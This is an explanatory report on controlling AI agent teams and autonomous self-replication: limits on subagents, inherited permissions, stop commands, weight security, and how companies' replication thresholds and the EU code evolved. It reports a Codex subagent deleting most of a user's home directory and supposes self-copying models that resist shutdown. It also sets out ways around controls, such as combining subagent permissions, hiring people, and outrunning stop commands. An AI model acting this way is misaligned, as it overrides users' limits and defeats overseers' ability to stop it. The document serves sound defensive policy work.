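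| Subagents each agent may start | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 |

If each agent can start 20 subagents and there are three layers of subagents, there can be up to 8,421 agents, including the first. Halving the number each may start cuts this maximum to 1,111, while removing a layer cuts it to 421. A limit on the total number of agents, or on the budget they share, is simpler and harder to get around than limits on subagents per agent or layers.

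The best evidence for limiting the depth of agent teams is the office-task experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which adding levels of supervisors beyond the first led to many more unauthorised actions but few more completed tasks. A shallow team is therefore a sensible default for work with payments or private data. Limiting depth for all work would be a mistake, because it could have ruled out the Navier–Stokes run, where software could check the result.

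Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At certain points in the chain, an agent must either take responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent can't bear legal responsibility, so the first option works only if a company has agreed to bear it.

### Fewer permissions at every step

A subagent should never be able to do more than the agent that started it. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would give it only the permissions its own task needs. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, then

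*P*(subagent) ⊆ *P*(parent).

The baker's lead agent can search the web, send messages and spend $100. The permits subagent only needs to read the council's website, so its access can be limited to that and expire when it sends its report. If a malicious web page takes control of the subagent, the subagent still can't spend the baker's money.

Software can enforce limits on what an agent can do even when its instructions are garbled. In the payment task that Xu and colleagues set, agents without the payment tool could not have paid anyone, however badly the lead agent restated the job. The Codex subagent that deleted most of a user's home directory could not have done so if it had been given access only to the project folder.

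Somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs, and that takes time. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and an impatient operator may grant it full access.

Even strict rules on subagents' permissions leave gaps. If one subagent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send email, together they can leak records that neither could leak alone. A subagent can also persuade an agent with more permissions to act for it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

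An agent with no permission to open a bank account can get around that restriction by paying a person to open one. Permission to hire is therefore close to permission to do anything a stranger will do for money, so subagents shouldn't inherit it by default. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that MCP software should block high-risk marketplace jobs until a human approves them.

### Identifiers, logs and one stop command

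To stop a whole team, the operator has to know which copies belong to it. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent an identifier that is cryptographically protected against forgery and can link subagents to the agent that created them. If the baker's lead agent were number 48, its subagents could be 48.1, 48.2 and 48.3, and a helper that 48.2 started would be 48.2.1. A command to stop 48 would then apply to all of them.

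The command should end the sessions and cancel their permissions. A copy that misses the command could then keep running, but it couldn't spend money or open files. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling access along the whole chain when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

Shared logs let an investigator trace who passed which task to whom. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. OpenAI's new monitoring system requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). At that rate, monitoring the baker's three subagents would add $2.40 to their $12 bill. The logs would also contain any private information the agents had read.

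OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research. According to a 2026 report in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, models train without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of a command.

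That is fast enough to interrupt most attempts to move a model. Transferring the 119-gigabyte file in Palisade's test within 35 seconds would require a connection of about 27 gigabits a second. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the command, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

A stop command also doesn't reach the people an agent has hired. If the baker stops her agent on Saturday morning, the photographer it hired is already on the way to the market. The hiring marketplace would have to cancel the open jobs, tell the workers, and pay those who had started.

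### Protecting weights, cloud accounts and devices

Developers can make closed weights hard to steal. Anthropic's policy history (2026) lists controls the company planned in October 2024. Several people would have to authorise access to the weights, access would be temporary, and researchers' tools would work without direct access to them. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

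Another control is to limit how fast data can leave the network. Copying a one-terabyte model file over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit also slows researchers who have a good reason to move large files.

Anthropic recommends that the most capable models have security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it if competitors don't.

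Cloud companies can check who is renting their chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. There is some evidence that identity checks help, since they were one of the things models had trouble with in *RepliBench*. But they don't stop an agent that uses a stolen account or an accomplice, and they don't affect people who own their chips. A rule that covered only large customers would also miss a self-copying agent that needs just one chip at a time.

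Device makers can remove default passwords and supply updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security support for most new connected products from December 2027, but it won't fix the old television boxes already in people's homes. Unlike the other measures, better device security works no matter who built the replicator or which model it uses.

### How companies changed their thresholds for replication

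AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. The three largest American developers once treated replication as a main warning sign but have since moved it out of that category.

| Company | Earlier treatment | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2023, the ability triggered stronger safeguards | From October 2024, it prompted more testing; the July 2026 policy has no separate threshold |
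| OpenAI | From 2023, it belonged to a closely tracked category, "Model Autonomy" | From April 2025, it was a subject for research |
| Google DeepMind | From May 2024, the ability to run copies on rented hardware was a critical level | In 2025, the company replaced this with levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |

Anthropic explains in its policy's changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that replication at the level it had first considered didn't justify the stronger safeguards. Under the current policy, it instead assesses whether a widely trusted AI system could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, and whether AI can automate research.

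Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it poses a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The company left replication out of this group because it judged that its account of how replication would cause such harm was not yet mature enough.

The framework's definition of replication also excludes cases that depend on another tracked ability, such as hacking. A model that broke into servers to copy itself would therefore fall under cybersecurity, which still has firm thresholds. The framework no longer has a threshold for a self-copying model that rents machines instead of breaking into them, earns money and resists shutdown.

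In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company can't defend only against attacks it can describe in detail, especially when the threat is autonomous replication. The objection is stronger now, because models couldn't replicate reliably when the companies moved their thresholds, but by 2026 they could in simplified tests. The economic obstacles to a replicator that pays for its own computing power still support OpenAI's caution, but they don't apply to one that steals it.

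A threshold can have a real effect but still depend on the company that sets, applies and revises it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came near that level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, classed Astra as Critical and required stronger safeguards for its release.

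GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, raises a similar concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still relies largely on the company's own reporting. But GovAI would rather a company be honest about limits than make promises it won't keep.

### The European code and the proposed red lines

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The chapter lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk, so signatories have to consider it even if their own frameworks have no threshold for it.

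Under the code, companies decide how much risk is acceptable and must justify their decisions to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't ban replication or set a test score that a model must stay below. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the code and Californian law. The framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades its developer's or user's controls.

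At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which called for governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 and gave a ban on unauthorised self-replication as an example.

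What a rule against AI self-replication covers depends on its wording. A ban on the ability to replicate would arguably cover several open-weight models that anyone can already download. A ban on replication without human approval would not cover a model that a criminal has told to spread, because the instruction is itself approval. If "copy" includes every new session, the rule would also ban ordinary subagents.

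A better rule would forbid installing or releasing a self-spreading AI system on machines without their owners' consent. It would also require developers to test whether a model can spread itself before they publish its weights. The rule would still be difficult to enforce, because inspectors can count large data centres but a model that fits on one chip can run almost anywhere.

### Where open weights and anonymity defeat the rules

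| Measure | Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | Anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and verified clients | Work if the marketplace insists on them | Fail if the operator buys or steals an identity |
| Spending caps | Work at the marketplace or payment company | Weakened by new accounts |
| Limits on subagents and permissions | The operator can remove them | A provider can enforce them on each account |
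| Identifiers and stop commands | Need the operator's cooperation | Reach only the accounts that the provider can link |
| Protection of weights | Useless, because the file is public | Works for closed models |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Irrelevant unless the operator rents machines | Weakened by accomplices and stolen accounts |
| Device security | Works | Works |
| Company thresholds | Can affect the decision to publish, but not later use | Work only through the provider's safeguards |

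Operators of open-weight models can still identify themselves. A roofing firm that runs one on its own server, for example, can register with a marketplace, accept a spending cap and give its agents identifiers. Honest operators would have a reason to give their agents identifiers if large marketplaces refused agents without them.

An operator who hides and runs the model privately is hard to limit, because no provider can close the account or read the logs. Measures can then work only where the agent has to pay a person, rent a machine or break into one. The operator can avoid marketplaces by contacting people directly, but then loses the convenience that made hiring cheap.

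### Would early rules protect people or block useful services?

Supporters of early rules argue that the market won't provide enough protection. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that compete on speed and price to skip expensive checks. They would make some checks compulsory for tasks such as payments and handling health data. Chan and colleagues doubt that companies will offer as much oversight as society needs, because some controls would reduce their income. Workers also have little power to demand protection when dozens apply for each job.

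Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channels to websites, separate from those for human visitors, so that a company could shut the agent channel during an attack and leave people's access alone. Agents would have a reason to use such channels while they still had trouble with web pages made for people. That incentive disappears as agents get better at using ordinary pages, which is another argument for introducing the channels early.

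The first objection to such rules is that they cost small marketplaces more per job. If complying costs a marketplace $100,000 a year, that adds 10 cents to each job on a site with a million jobs, but $20 on a site with 5,000. The small site would probably close and the large one would gain customers, leaving workers with fewer places to find work. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety could become a luxury for users if thorough checks are expensive.

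Detailed rules can also become outdated. Anthropic dropped its fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid, and its first replication threshold lasted about a year. A law with the same contents would have been harder to correct, but it would have kept the threshold in place while the companies reconsidered it, which is what critics of the changes wanted.

Rules can make a service more useful by making people willing to try it. Chan and colleagues mention the American law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. The law creates work for banks and shops, but it lets a customer give a card number to an unfamiliar shop without risking everything in the account. Similarly, a worker who knew that the payment was in escrow and that somebody had verified the client might accept jobs that now look too risky.

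The case is stronger for a few early duties that make sense however the technology develops. Marketplaces could disclose when an agent is the client, keep a verified name on file and hold the worker's pay before the work starts. Compulsory human approval is slower and more intrusive, so it suits only jobs that could seriously hurt somebody. A baker's agent could still book a photographer on Friday night for Saturday morning, but a request to find and approach a named stranger would have to wait for a person's approval.
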